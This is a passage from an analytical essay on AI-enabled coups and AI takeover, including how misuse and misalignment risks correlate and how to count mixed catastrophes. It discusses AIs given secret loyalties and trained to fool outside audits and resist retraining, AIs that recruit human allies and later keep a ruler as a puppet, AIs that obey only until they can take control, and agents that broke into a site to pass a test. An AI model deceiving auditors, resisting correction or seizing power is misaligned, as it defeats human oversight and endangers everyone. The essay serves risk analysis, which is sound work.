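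It is hard to say how much this adds to the risk. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a company planning a coup would want to spread its AI faster and further than it otherwise would. Davidson said he hadn't thought of this, and agreed that a company worried about misalignment might hold back. But he expects companies to deploy their AI widely anyway, and Filan accepted that deploying 20 per cent more would probably not be decisive. The size of the effect therefore depends on how cautious the developer would have been without the plot, since a careful company could drop many more precautions than a careless one.

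### Whether the plotter should be afraid

Filan suggested that doubts about an AI's loyalty might deter people from using it to seize power. A company that succeeds in making an AI secretly loyal has shown that an AI can pursue a hidden goal while appearing to serve someone else, so it should worry that the AI is deceiving the company too. If the head of the company were 95 per cent sure of the AI's loyalty, he might still not accept a 5 per cent chance of handing it the world, especially as heads of AI companies already seem to have comfortable lives.

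Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have very good internal tests for deception and train its AI to fool only the weaker tests that outsiders use. An AI can pass a test it has practised without being able to pass a harder one it has never seen. Teaching an AI to deceive auditors also makes it better at deceiving, but he didn't see why it would turn the AI against the company. If the company had already decided that its AI was safe enough to sell, it might see little extra danger in making the AI loyal.

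This partly answers Filan, but it assumes that the company does its best testing before a coup. The people who run the best tests are also well placed to discover what the chief executive is planning. He could keep them away from the model and lose the benefit of their tests, or bring them into the plot and hope that none of them reveals it.

Filan's argument also depends on the plotter's ambition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values ruling the world at 1 and rule by an AI at 0, and that his coup is certain to succeed unless the AI betrays him. If he values his present life at 0.97, he will accept at most a 3 per cent chance of betrayal, so Filan's one in twenty would deter him. If he values it at 0.6, he will accept up to 40 per cent. A president who expects to go to prison when he leaves office might accept 90 per cent. The people most likely to attempt a coup are therefore also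 those who would accept the highest risk of AI rule, a risk the rest of humanity would share without sharing the prize.

Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before AIs develop aims of their own and successfully conceal them. A plotter can have a large team of AIs spend months working out how to hide a loyalty, whereas an AI that became misaligned by accident would have to work out by itself how to pass the tests and when it was safe to stop pretending. If he is right, there may be a period when a plotter could trust a secretly loyal AI with some justification. A coup during that period would be less likely to end with the AI in charge, but the period would still be dangerous for democracy.

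### Whether a planted loyalty stays under control

To benefit from a secret loyalty, a plotter has to solve a version of the alignment problem, since the AI must serve him in particular. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) imagines that Kim Jong Un wants an American model to behave normally except on subjects such as sanctions and nuclear policy, where it should gently favour North Korea. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, or to be evil in many situations. Banerjee cites the emergent misalignment experiments as an example of such a failure.

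Banerjee sees little evidence so far that this would stop a plotter. In a small experiment described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a chosen politician in several models. The loyalty mostly stayed with that politician, though in one variant it spread to similar politicians. Banerjee expects this kind of control to improve as models do.

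That is a reason to take plotters seriously, but it isn't strong evidence that they could keep control during a coup. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes narrow loyalties, which appear only in particular situations or lead only to particular actions, from broad ones, where the AI judges for itself when and how to help. It says that researchers have shown narrow loyalties to be feasible, but that nobody yet knows whether current methods can produce broad ones. A general who wants an AI to run a coup needs it to have a fairly broad loyalty, because no instructions written in advance would cover everything that could happen.

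A lasting loyalty would also be difficult to correct. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who plants one in the ninth month of a year's training. Unless the AI resists change, the last three months of legitimate training may remove the loyalty, so the attacker has to teach it to protect its goals, even by pretending to have accepted new ones. He could plant the loyalty at the very end of training instead, but companies keep training their models after release. If he makes a mistake and the AI is loyal to something slightly different, he has already taught it to resist the retraining that would fix this.

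He will probably need an AI to do the planting as well. Banerjee thinks the work will be too hard for one researcher without much help, and expects attackers to direct an automated AI researcher to do it. The attacker must then trust that the automated researcher has made the next model loyal to him and not to itself. If each generation of AI builds the next, he has to trust every generation, and he will understand less and less of what they do.

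Someone else might also take over the loyalty. One participant in the discussion of the coups report was as worried about hackers as about leaders, since a hacker who impersonated the trusted person could stage the same coup. Presumably an AI could too. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* argues that an AI with a broad secret loyalty learns to infer what an absent person wants and to serve that person while appearing to obey the people present. If the AI mainly wants rewards, it might then be readier to serve any other distant party that seemed able to provide them, even after its developer had removed the original loyalty. The post offers no experiments, and its argument applies only to very capable AIs that care about future rewards. But people who recruit spies have the same worry, because someone willing to betray one employer may well betray another.

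### With whom a secretly loyal AI is misaligned

The executive's secretly loyal AI was aligned with him and misaligned with the rest of his company. An army that buys such an AI and uses it to control drones also becomes responsible for it, so the AI is misaligned with the army too.

If the company's whole leadership is part of the plot, the AI is aligned with everyone in the company whose intentions count, but it remains misaligned with the army. If the company uses the AI only on its own computers, to plan a coup and write propaganda, nobody responsible for the AI has been deceived. The case is then misuse without misalignment, however badly the public fares.

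Kwon and colleagues define a secret loyalty as one that somebody caused intentionally and that the AI's operators, auditors and users don't know about. This definition excludes a real case they discuss. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, Grok was mildly misaligned, because it paid more attention to Musk than xAI intended, though the behaviour would have looked much the same if Musk had planted it.

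A plotter could lose control of an AI whose loyalty to him worked at first. The executive might change his mind a week before the coup and order his AI to stop. If he trained it to follow his instructions, it should obey. But if he trained it to advance his interests and resist anyone who tries to remove its loyalty, it might decide that he is under pressure, or that an impostor is using his account, and go ahead. The AI would then be misaligned with everyone, including him. He would still be guilty of misuse, since he planted the loyalty to seize power and changed his mind too late to prevent the coup.

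### When the AI does the recruiting

The plot could also begin with an AI, which offers people power and gains influence by helping them. In what appears to be his reply, Davidson calls this "divide and rule", a classic strategy for a misaligned AI. An AI might help a minister defeat her rivals and then have access to her whole department once she had won. The recruited helper who smuggled out an AI's weights is a criminal example of the same idea, but a minister could do much more for the AI without breaking any law.

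The reply says, with an "i believe", that this happened with the conquistadors. We can check this against the letters Hernán Cortés wrote to his king about the conquest of Mexico. In the third letter, from 1522, he explains that he couldn't stop the looting of the Aztec capital because he had about 900 Spaniards and there were more than 150,000 native allies. He may well have exaggerated the number of allies, but historians agree that they far outnumbered the Spaniards, and Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) includes the belief that the Spaniards won alone as one of its seven myths.

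Some of the allies were the kind of ambitious people the reply is about. Ixtlilxochitl, a prince of Texcoco, had disputed the throne with a brother whom the Aztec emperor supported, and he brought soldiers to Cortés's side. Tlaxcala, the most important ally, fits less well. It was an independent state that the Aztecs had fought for decades and cut off from salt and cotton. Its leaders first fought Cortés, then joined him largely to defeat an old enemy. Tlaxcala did better than most, keeping its native government and various privileges under Spanish rule, though epidemics killed much of its population.

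The comparison therefore supports the main point, that an outsider with few forces can gain a country by taking sides in its quarrels. It also shows that the outsider can exploit motives other than greed. The reply argues that proper processes against illegitimate power-seeking would make the strategy harder for an AI. Such processes might have stopped someone like Ixtlilxochitl, but people like the Tlaxcalans, who have a serious grievance and an enemy at the border, could accept an AI's help without breaking any rule against seizing power. A small country that expects an invasion would be an obvious place for an AI to start.

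Two differences limit what one can learn from Mexico. The Spaniards unintentionally brought smallpox, which killed a great many of their enemies. The allies also knew that Cortés was a foreigner with his own king, so they could at least try to bargain with him, whereas a politician who takes advice from an AI may think of it as a tool and not realize that she has made an alliance.

### The ruler who only thinks he rules

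Finnveden described a borderline case and asked whether it is a human takeover or an AI takeover. After a coup, the leader believes he is in charge, but the AIs are almost guaranteed to end up in control. They keep him in place for now because he is useful in international politics. Other governments may prefer to negotiate with a human dictator, and they would probably unite against an AI that openly ruled a country.

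The answer depends partly on when one asks. Suppose the coup happens in year 1 and the AIs stop needing the leader in year 10:

| Year | What happens | Who seems to hold power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AIs seize the country and carry out the leader's orders | The leader |
| 5 | He signs treaties that the AIs drafted, and they carry out his orders | The leader |
| 10 | Other countries can no longer threaten the AIs | The leader |
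| 12 | He orders the AIs to shut down half their data centres, and they ignore him | The AIs |

Someone classifying this takeover would call it a human takeover in year 5 and an AI takeover in year 12, and would be right both times about whose orders the AIs were following.

One could object that the leader never held power, because the AIs would have refused the order about the data centres in year 1 as well. This is a better way to think about power, since a person who gets his way only when nobody minds has little of it. By this standard, Finnveden's case is an AI takeover from the start. The requirement that control be lasting also supports this classification, because the leader was always going to lose control.

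The date still matters under the better standard. In a variant of the case, the AIs are sincerely loyal until year 8, when they retrain themselves to deal with a new military threat and become misaligned by accident. They would have shut down the data centres in year 5 but not in year 9. The leader really ruled for seven years and then became a puppet, perhaps without noticing any change. Anyone classifying this takeover has to name a date or, as the power rule does, wait for the end, which a forecaster asked about the next ten years can't do.

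Something similar happened in Peru after the Spaniards executed the emperor Atahualpa in 1533. Francisco Pizarro made Manco, a young prince from a rival branch of the family, the new Inca. John Hemming's *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970) describes how Manco at first welcomed the Spaniards, who had helped to drive his enemies out of Cuzco. The Spaniards needed him because his subjects obeyed him, and in early 1534 many people in Cuzco, including Manco, would have said that he ruled Peru. Within about two years of making him Inca, the Spaniards were imprisoning and abusing him. In 1536 he escaped and besieged Cuzco with a huge army, but failed to take the city.

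Finnveden pointed out that the choice of label changes the statistics but not the danger. Suppose ten coups appear to succeed, but in three of them the new ruler is an AI's puppet. If all ten count as human takeovers, AI takeover follows three of the ten. If the three puppet cases count as AI takeovers from the start, AI takeover follows none of the seven remaining human takeovers. Three of the ten coups lead to AI rule either way, so a claim that AI takeover is unlikely after a successful human takeover may reflect only how puppets are classified.

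The leader would presumably want to know which group he is in. He could test his AIs by giving them an order they might dislike, but an AI that was waiting for year 10 would obey most orders to keep him happy. He would learn much only from an order that seriously threatened its plans, and if the AI refused, the only army he could use to enforce the order would be the one the AI was running.

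## Whether the two risks rise and fall together

To estimate how likely misuse and misalignment are to occur together, a forecaster needs to know how the two risks are related as well as the probability of each. They are directly linked when someone plotting a coup trusts a misaligned AI to help, because stopping the coup also stops whatever the AI would have done with it. The risks can also be connected when nobody attempts a coup. If AI companies were hurried and secretive, the world might suffer from both, but if people had learned to make AI perfectly obedient, there might be little misalignment and a great deal of misuse.

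### Correlation, causation and pre-emption

Two events are *positively correlated* if the probability that both happen is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. They are *negatively correlated* if it is smaller, and independent if it is equal. If two events are positively correlated, learning that one has happened raises the probability of the other.

Two events can be correlated without either causing the other. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so a person with one is more likely than average to have the other. Sometimes one also leads to the other, as when drugs for the cancer damage the heart. One event can also pre-empt the other. A smoker who dies of a heart attack at sixty can't die of lung cancer at seventy, so heart disease reduces the number of cancer deaths among smokers even though smoking makes both diseases more likely.

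How the two risks are connected affects whether reducing one also reduces the other. If misuse and misalignment merely share a cause, preventing misuse leaves misalignment as likely as before, and only removing the cause reduces both. If coup attempts weaken people's control over AI, preventing them also prevents some AI takeovers. If a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover, stopping the human takeover makes an AI takeover more likely. All three could be true at once.

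### Causes that the two risks share

Fast progress is the most obvious shared cause, because an AI must be very capable to take over the world, whether for itself or for someone else. The post *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that even an AI that easily escaped a maximally reckless company would still have to outcompete humanity. It predicts that misalignment risk will rise rapidly around the time AIs can replace large parts of human mental work, which is also roughly when they could replace a dictator's officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how countries or companies at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation while they still have the influence.

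Progress can also make testing harder. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, 2026) describes AI models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even far more than they used on almost any task in training. A model that learned with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text) might still get better at a million. Tillman thinks this makes it much harder to rule out dangerous capabilities by testing. A tester with a modest computing budget can't be sure what the model could do for a hostile government that used a thousand times as much, or for itself if it got hold of the computers. He believes developers began to master this kind of scaling only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields, so it may not yet matter much elsewhere.

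Racing raises both risks too, since a company in a hurry will probably cut both its tests for hidden goals and its checks on dangerous customers. Weak security also raises both. Thieves who steal a model's weights are effectively in the position of its designers, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, and can retrain it for their own purposes. A misaligned AI could use the same security weakness to copy its weights out. A lack of outside scrutiny helps an executive hide a loyalty he planted in a model, and it also leaves unintended faults undiscovered.

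Market concentration also connects the two risks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure in these services could cause failures at many companies at once. The effect on those companies would be much the same whether the fault came from careless training or from a spy.

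### A tense world and a calm one

An invented example shows how shared causes affect the *overlap*, the probability that a catastrophe falls under both misuse and misalignment. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out tense, with racing and poor security, or calm, and that the two risks are independent within each world. The overlap in each world is then the product of the two risks' probabilities in that world.

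| | Misuse | Misalignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense world | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Calm world | 2% | 6% | 0.12% |
| Average | 11% | 18% | 3.06% |

A forecaster who knew only the averages and assumed independence would multiply 11 per cent by 18 per cent and get an overlap of 1.98 per cent. The true figure is about one and a half times that, because misuse is ten times as likely in the tense world. A forecaster who learns that misuse has contributed to a catastrophe should therefore raise her probability of being in the tense world from 50 to 91 per cent, which raises her probability of misalignment from 18 to 28 per cent.

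The correlation coefficient, the usual measure of correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, is only 0.09 here. Coefficients for rare events are often small, so a forecaster could reasonably call the two risks almost uncorrelated and still badly misestimate the overlap.

Neither risk causes the other in this example. Preventing all misuse would leave the risk of misalignment at 18 per cent. Ensuring that the world was calm would reduce the risk of misuse to 2 per cent and the risk of misalignment to 6 per cent.

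### Why obedience might pull them apart

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a common cause that affects the two risks in opposite directions. They call it the AGI alignment dilemma, and it has three steps:

1. A misaligned AGI will probably find power useful, whatever its goals are, because power helps with almost anything. If it is able to dominate humanity, it may well do so.
2. An AGI that is aligned with its operators will dominate humanity for them if that is what they want.
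3. People can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores them, so making AI more obedient makes such plans easier.

More alignment therefore means less risk of AI takeover and more risk of misuse, if nothing else changes.

One objection to the first step is that a moderate amount of power might serve most goals about as well as an extreme amount, and seizing the extreme amount has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for an AI far superior to humans, and that some goals have no natural stopping point. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure can always use more resources, unlike one that wants to have fun tonight. Another objection is that an AI might act on habits picked up in training instead of consistently pursuing one goal. They reply that training keeps the habits that work, and that grabbing power might be one of them. They claim only that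 the argument is credible, which seems right given how little direct evidence there is about AGI.

*The Alignment Trap*, a forum post, extends the danger of singular loyalty from coups to organisations that already hold power. It argues that well-aligned AI could let a repressive government or an exploitative company act as a single unit.

If this is right, uncertainty about how hard alignment is should make the two risks negatively correlated. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, misuse has a probability of 18 per cent and misalignment 4 per cent. If it is hard, the figures are 4 per cent and 32 per cent. The averages are again 11 and 18 per cent, but the overlap is 1 per cent, about half of the 2 per cent expected if the two risks were independent. Tension could vary at the same time. If tension and the difficulty of alignment are independent and their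 effects multiply, the overlap is about 1.5 per cent, a little below that 2 per cent. Nobody could tell from this figure alone that two strong influences were pushing the overlap in opposite directions.

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about how the two risks are related. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasons people give for their opinions, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. It describes the dispute as partly about whether misuse displaces or compounds the risk from autonomous systems. If the eight are right, there is little risk of misalignment but the risk of misuse remains, so a forecaster who is unsure whether they are right has another reason to expect some negative correlation between the two.

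### What particular techniques do

Whether obedience has this double effect depends on how developers produce it, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the main methods. The most widely used techniques train a model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, another AI makes the judgements. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, harmless and honest.

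Training a model to be harmless helps prevent misuse, but training it to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to a criminal, who also wants accurate instructions. He can often get around the harmlessness training with clever wording, or undo it with a little further training if he has the necessary access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even with no specific training in harmlessness. They also quote the inventors of constitutional AI, who admitted that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

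Representation engineering gives more precise control. Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, then increase or decrease it. The same method can make a model more honest or more deceitful, depending on who uses it. It requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers don't have. Developers can use it, as can anyone who steals the model or downloads published weights.

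Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, is supposed to stop an AI from resisting when people discover that its goals are wrong. But whoever controls a corrigible AI can also change it so that it helps them misuse it. Making an AI less agentic, so that it pursues fewer goals of its own, lowers the risk of misalignment but also removes a possible obstacle to misuse, since an AI with no goals can't have the goal of refusing to be misused.

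Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness, which means keeping an AI's behaviour stable on unusual inputs, including trick requests. Robustness research doesn't give anyone a new way to choose what the AI does, so it doesn't enable misuse as directly. But if an AI's goals were wrong to begin with, making it robust also makes it harder to redirect. They also see promise in AI control, which covers methods that keep an AI's work safe even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, but they expect it to be hard to apply without other drawbacks.

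They conclude that some influential techniques probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. The size of the increase depends on what aligned AI is compared with. Their basic argument compares it with AI that has no alignment at all, which would be no use to coup plotters or to customers. A more practical comparison is between models that already follow instructions fairly well and the same models with further alignment. Claude was already obedient enough for the spies who directed its attacks in 2025, so further alignment may add little risk of crimes of that kind. An AI-enabled coup would require the AI to stay loyal through months of changing plans, so better obedience could still add a lot of risk there.

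### Avoiding the trade-off

Some philosophers think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "aligned", because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. An AI aligned with a group can harm people outside it, but nobody is outside a group that includes every being whose interests count morally. This refutes the argument from definition, but they acknowledge that it offers little protection in practice, because anyone who can retrain the AI can align it with a smaller group.

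Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to want power for itself but too unreliable to use in a conspiracy. Another might be obedient enough to commit one catastrophic crime for its user but misaligned enough to take over later. *Static* alignment means that the AI's goals match its operators' goals now, while *dynamic* alignment means that they keep matching as the operators change their minds. A would-be dictator needs dynamic alignment for any plan that lasts long enough to change. An AI with only static alignment would frustrate him, but it would also become misaligned with honest operators whenever they changed their minds.

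A more attractive possibility is an AI that won't help anyone, including itself, seize power, which is roughly what Anthropic asks of Claude in its constitution. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. They doubt whether developers would give it that goal thoroughly enough, because customers don't usually want an assistant that resists them.

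*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) contrasts researchers who want to prevent AI takeover with others who want AI to behave judiciously in society. The second group often worries that AI is incompetent at some task and wants to make it more competent. The first group may object to that added competence. For example, an AI would need a good understanding of politics, law and deception to recognise a coup that the plotters have disguised as a routine exercise. That understanding would make it better at refusing to help them, but also better at planning a coup of its own.

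### What a successful coup would show

One kind of takeover might prevent the other by happening first. In a footnote, *AI-enabled coups* claims that the case for working to prevent coups is strong "even if human takeover is 1/10 as bad as AI takeover", because so few people work on it. A commenter objected that, on those figures, a human takeover could be very good news, because it would end the competition that causes most of the risk of AI takeover, and humanity would lose a tenth of the future instead of nearly all of it.

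Finnveden agreed that AI takeover would be less likely after a successful AI-enabled coup. The coup would end the race within that country, and it would be evidence that the AIs followed human orders, since they had seized the country for someone and given him control. But if the AIs obeyed, he argued, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely even without the coup. Successful human takeovers would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

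Another participant, apparently Davidson, doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower, since the race between countries would continue. The evidence from the handover was also weak, because a misaligned AI that had found it convenient to use people to take over the United States might keep using them until it had more power. And in a world where such a coup could happen, people would have neglected audits and security, so they would probably have neglected basic alignment work too.

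Finnveden answered that AI would already be very capable by the time a coup was possible. A country with a big lead could therefore soon end the international race, and a leader who had overthrown his own government would presumably be willing to try. He accepted that this argument fails if the race is very close. He thought the disagreement over the AI that keeps a useful ruler in place was partly about whether to call that a human takeover.

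How much a forecaster learns from the handover depends on how many misaligned AIs would wait. Suppose that aligned AIs always hand power to the plotter, and that before the coup the forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the AIs are misaligned.

- If misaligned AIs never hand it over, the handover proves that the AIs are aligned, and her 30 per cent falls to zero.
- If half of them would hand it over for the time being, it falls to about 18 per cent.
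- If nine in ten would, it falls only to about 28 per cent.

Neglected safety work raises her estimate again. If the possibility of a coup should have made her start from 50 per cent, and half of the misaligned AIs would wait, she ends at 33 per cent, slightly more worried than before the coup. The evidence would improve with time, because if the AIs still obey the ruler after his last foreign rival has surrendered, he knows more about them than he did in his first week.

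### When a human takeover would reduce the loss

The dispute is easier to settle in a simple model. Let the loss from an AI takeover be 1, the loss from a human takeover h, and the loss from no takeover zero. Now suppose that something makes a human takeover a little more likely. The added probability has to come from other futures. Let d be the share of it that comes from futures where AI would otherwise have taken over. In that share the loss changes from 1 to h, and in the rest it changes from 0 to h. The change in loss per unit of added probability is

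d × (h − 1) + (1 − d) × h = h − d.

At h = 0.1, the value of d decides whether the change is good or bad:

| Share drawn from AI-takeover futures | Change in loss per unit |
|---|---|
| d = 0.3 | −0.20 |
| d = 0.05 | +0.05 |

The commenter's argument fits the first row if AI takeover has a probability of 30 per cent and human takeovers replace all other futures in proportion to their probability. Finnveden's point about alignment going well supports something like the second row, where making human takeovers more likely does harm even though each is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

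The formula leaves out coups in which the AI keeps the power. If each added human takeover comes with f extra AI takeovers from plotters who lost control, the change becomes h − d + f. Choosing d and f separately is a mistake. Suppose AI would take over in three of ten possible futures without any coup. If somebody attempts a coup in all ten, and seven plotters keep control while three lose it to their AIs, there are still three AI takeovers. Pre-emption has not reduced their number, and each of the seven human takeovers adds 0.1 to the loss.

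That result doesn't depend on which futures the seven successful plotters came from. If they were typical, d and f are both 0.3. If their AIs were mostly obedient, both might be 0.05. A forecaster who uses the high value of d and forgets f is judging coups only by the plotters who succeeded. In this example, the coup attempts would reduce the total loss only if fewer than about 22 per cent of them ended with AIs in charge.

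A tenth may also be far too low for h. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans towards putting h above 1. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AIs for being kind and can watch them much more closely. Someone who would seize the world is likely to be worse than the average person and may be vengeful or sadistic, and an AI seems less likely to be either. An AI that took over would also be clever enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could take an AI's advice.

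Davidson compares only the people and AIs that actually seize power, and this counts against the AIs too. An AI takeover would show that attempts to make AI accept correction had failed. He thinks it would be weaker evidence about the AI's other values, which might still be fairly good. The weakest part of his case is its heavy reliance on how pleasant today's models are. He warns that future training may consist mostly of automated tasks, which reward an AI for getting things done and not for kindness. This warning seems to deserve a good deal of weight, given the agents that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

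If he is right that h is above 1, no amount of pre-emption can make a human takeover worthwhile, because d can't be above 1. This wouldn't show that alignment is a bad idea. A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that someone deciding whether to try to solve alignment should compare the average world where humans control AGI with the average world where AGI is in control. Many of the worlds under human control would have no dictator.

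### Safeguards that help with both risks, and some that may not

Safeguards also affect the correlation. If a measure lowers both risks and nobody knows whether governments will adopt it, both risks will be lower in the futures where they do than in the futures where they don't, which pushes the correlation up. Uncertainty about a measure that lowers one risk and raises the other pushes the correlation down.

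| Safeguard | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals | Can expose a planted loyalty | Can expose goals that nobody planted |
| Security against tampering | Makes it harder for an insider to plant a loyalty | Makes it harder for an AI to pass its goals on to its successors |
| Clear rules for military and government AI | Leave a plotter less room to bend its use | Leave a misaligned AI less room as well |
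| Slowing the race | Gives regulators time to act | Gives developers time to test and correct |
| Publishing the weights | Gives more people the chance to misuse them, but spreads power | Makes safe deployment harder to ensure, but helps outside researchers |
| A single centralised project | Puts the best AI under fewer people | May reduce competition and leave more time for safety |

The first four rows support a positive correlation. *AI-enabled coups* stresses how much the measures against coups overlap with those against AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for social measures that lower one risk without raising the other. Their candidates include outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm and checks on who is buying large amounts of computing power. They think social measures rarely lower one risk by raising the other,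 whereas simply funding more alignment research would run into the obedience problem. But they expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover, because no law could restrain a powerful enough AI once it had escaped.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, and they expected all 24 to be less severe if organisations and governments took pragmatic steps. Even with those steps, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 11 per cent for the centralisation of power. The survey is weak evidence that one remedy would reduce several risks, because the scenario assumed efforts against AI risks in general, and the experts could have been imagining a separate measure for each risk.

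The details of a safeguard can change its effect. Security that keeps out foreign thieves but does not restrain the chief executive protects his exclusive access, which is why *AI-enabled coups* recommends security that also holds against senior executives. Transparency about capabilities and computing power would help expose both a plot and a dangerous AI, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams that know how close their rivals are can become less careful.

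Restricting who can use a powerful model involves the same trade-off. *The Coup That Arrived Early* examines Glasswing, which gives a small coalition of organisations access to capabilities useful for a coup. The post accepts that the intentions behind it appear genuine, but argues that exclusive access creates a risk whether or not anyone means harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that concentration alone doesn't amount to a catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe from it has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail.

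The single centralised project is the clearest case of a possible trade-off. The participant who was apparently Davidson guessed that it would reduce the risk from misalignment and increase the risk of human takeover. Suppose it makes AI takeover five percentage points less likely and human takeover ten points more likely. If h is 0.1, the project reduces the expected loss by four points. If h is 1, it increases the loss by five, and the two effects cancel at h = 0.5. People who agree about the project's effects could therefore still disagree about whether to build it. *AI-enabled coups* advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any such project coup-proof. For military AI, it recommends buying from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough systems to stage a coup.

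## How to count a mixed catastrophe once

A government deciding whether to centralise AI development might ask one analyst for the risk of misuse and another for the risk of misalignment, then add the two figures. If both analysts counted the failed ruler's case, the sum includes it twice. Subtracting the probability of catastrophes that are both misuse and misalignment would correct the sum, but the government asked neither analyst to estimate that probability.

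### A ledger of 1,000 futures

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, sorted by what contributes to a catastrophe in each. All the numbers are invented.

| | Misalignment contributes | Misalignment doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse contributes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Misuse doesn't | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The 800 futures have no catastrophe. For simplicity, the ledger leaves out catastrophes with purely structural causes. The careless deployer and the fearful racer belong among the 100, because nobody misuses AI in either case. The failed ruler belongs among the 40.

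The first analyst finds misuse in 100 futures and reports a risk of 10 per cent. The second finds misalignment in 140 and reports 14 per cent. The sum is 24 per cent, but there are only 200 catastrophes, so the true total is 20 per cent. The extra four points are the 40 mixed futures, which both analysts counted. The general formula is

P(misuse or misalignment) = P(misuse) + P(misalignment) − P(both),

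where "or" includes the futures with both. Here it gives 10 + 14 − 4 = 20 per cent.

Even if nobody knows the overlap, the two reported risks limit the total. The overlap can't exceed the smaller risk, 10 per cent, so the total lies between 14 per cent, if every misuse catastrophe also involves misalignment, and 24 per cent, if none does. If the two risks were independent, the overlap would be 1.4 per cent and the total 22.6 per cent. The ledger's overlap is nearly three times that 1.4 per cent, so its two risks are positively correlated, perhaps because they share causes such as racing.

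Small risks have a small overlap relative to their size only if they are close to independent, though people sometimes ignore the overlap just because both risks are small. If the risks were 1 per cent and 1.4 per cent, independence would make the overlap negligible, at 0.014 per cent. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent, which is just as wide a range in proportion.

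These limits also assume that both analysts counted the mixed futures. They might not have:

| Misuse analyst | Misalignment analyst | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them: 10% | Counts them: 14% | 24% |
| Counts them: 10% | Leaves them out: 10% | 20% |
| Leaves them out: 6% | Counts them: 14% | 20% |
| Leaves them out: 6% | Leaves them out: 10% | 16% |

A reader who sees only the figures 10 and 14 can't treat 24 as a maximum, because the true total would be higher if both analysts had left the mixed futures out of their figures.

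The usual argument about AI-enabled coups assumes that people have largely solved alignment. An analyst who estimates misuse on that assumption looks only at the 860 futures where misalignment does no harm, finds misuse in 60 of them and reports 7 per cent. Adding this to the 14 per cent for misalignment gives 21 per cent, which is slightly too high because the 7 per cent applies to only 86 per cent of the futures. Multiplying the 7 per cent by 0.86 before adding gives the correct total of 20 per cent.

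### What removing one cause would prevent

The government will also want to know how many catastrophes it could prevent by eliminating misuse or misalignment. The ledger doesn't contain the answer, because it records that both contributed to the 40 mixed catastrophes but not whether both were necessary. The but-for test would have to settle that for each one. The two extremes look like this:

| | Both needed in the 40 | Either enough in the 40 |
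|---|---|---|
| Removing misuse alone prevents | 100 | 60 |
| Removing misalignment alone prevents | 140 | 100 |
| Sum | 240, or 120% of the total | 160, or 80% of the total |
| Removing both prevents | 200 | 200 |

If both causes were needed, removing either one prevents the catastrophe in all 40 mixed futures, and each programme can fairly claim credit for all 40. Removing one prevents none of them if either cause was enough, because the other still brings about the catastrophe. If both were needed in half of the 40 and either was enough in the other half, removing one cause would prevent 80 catastrophes and removing the other would prevent 120, which add up to exactly 200. So shares that add up to 100 per cent don't show that the causes are separate.

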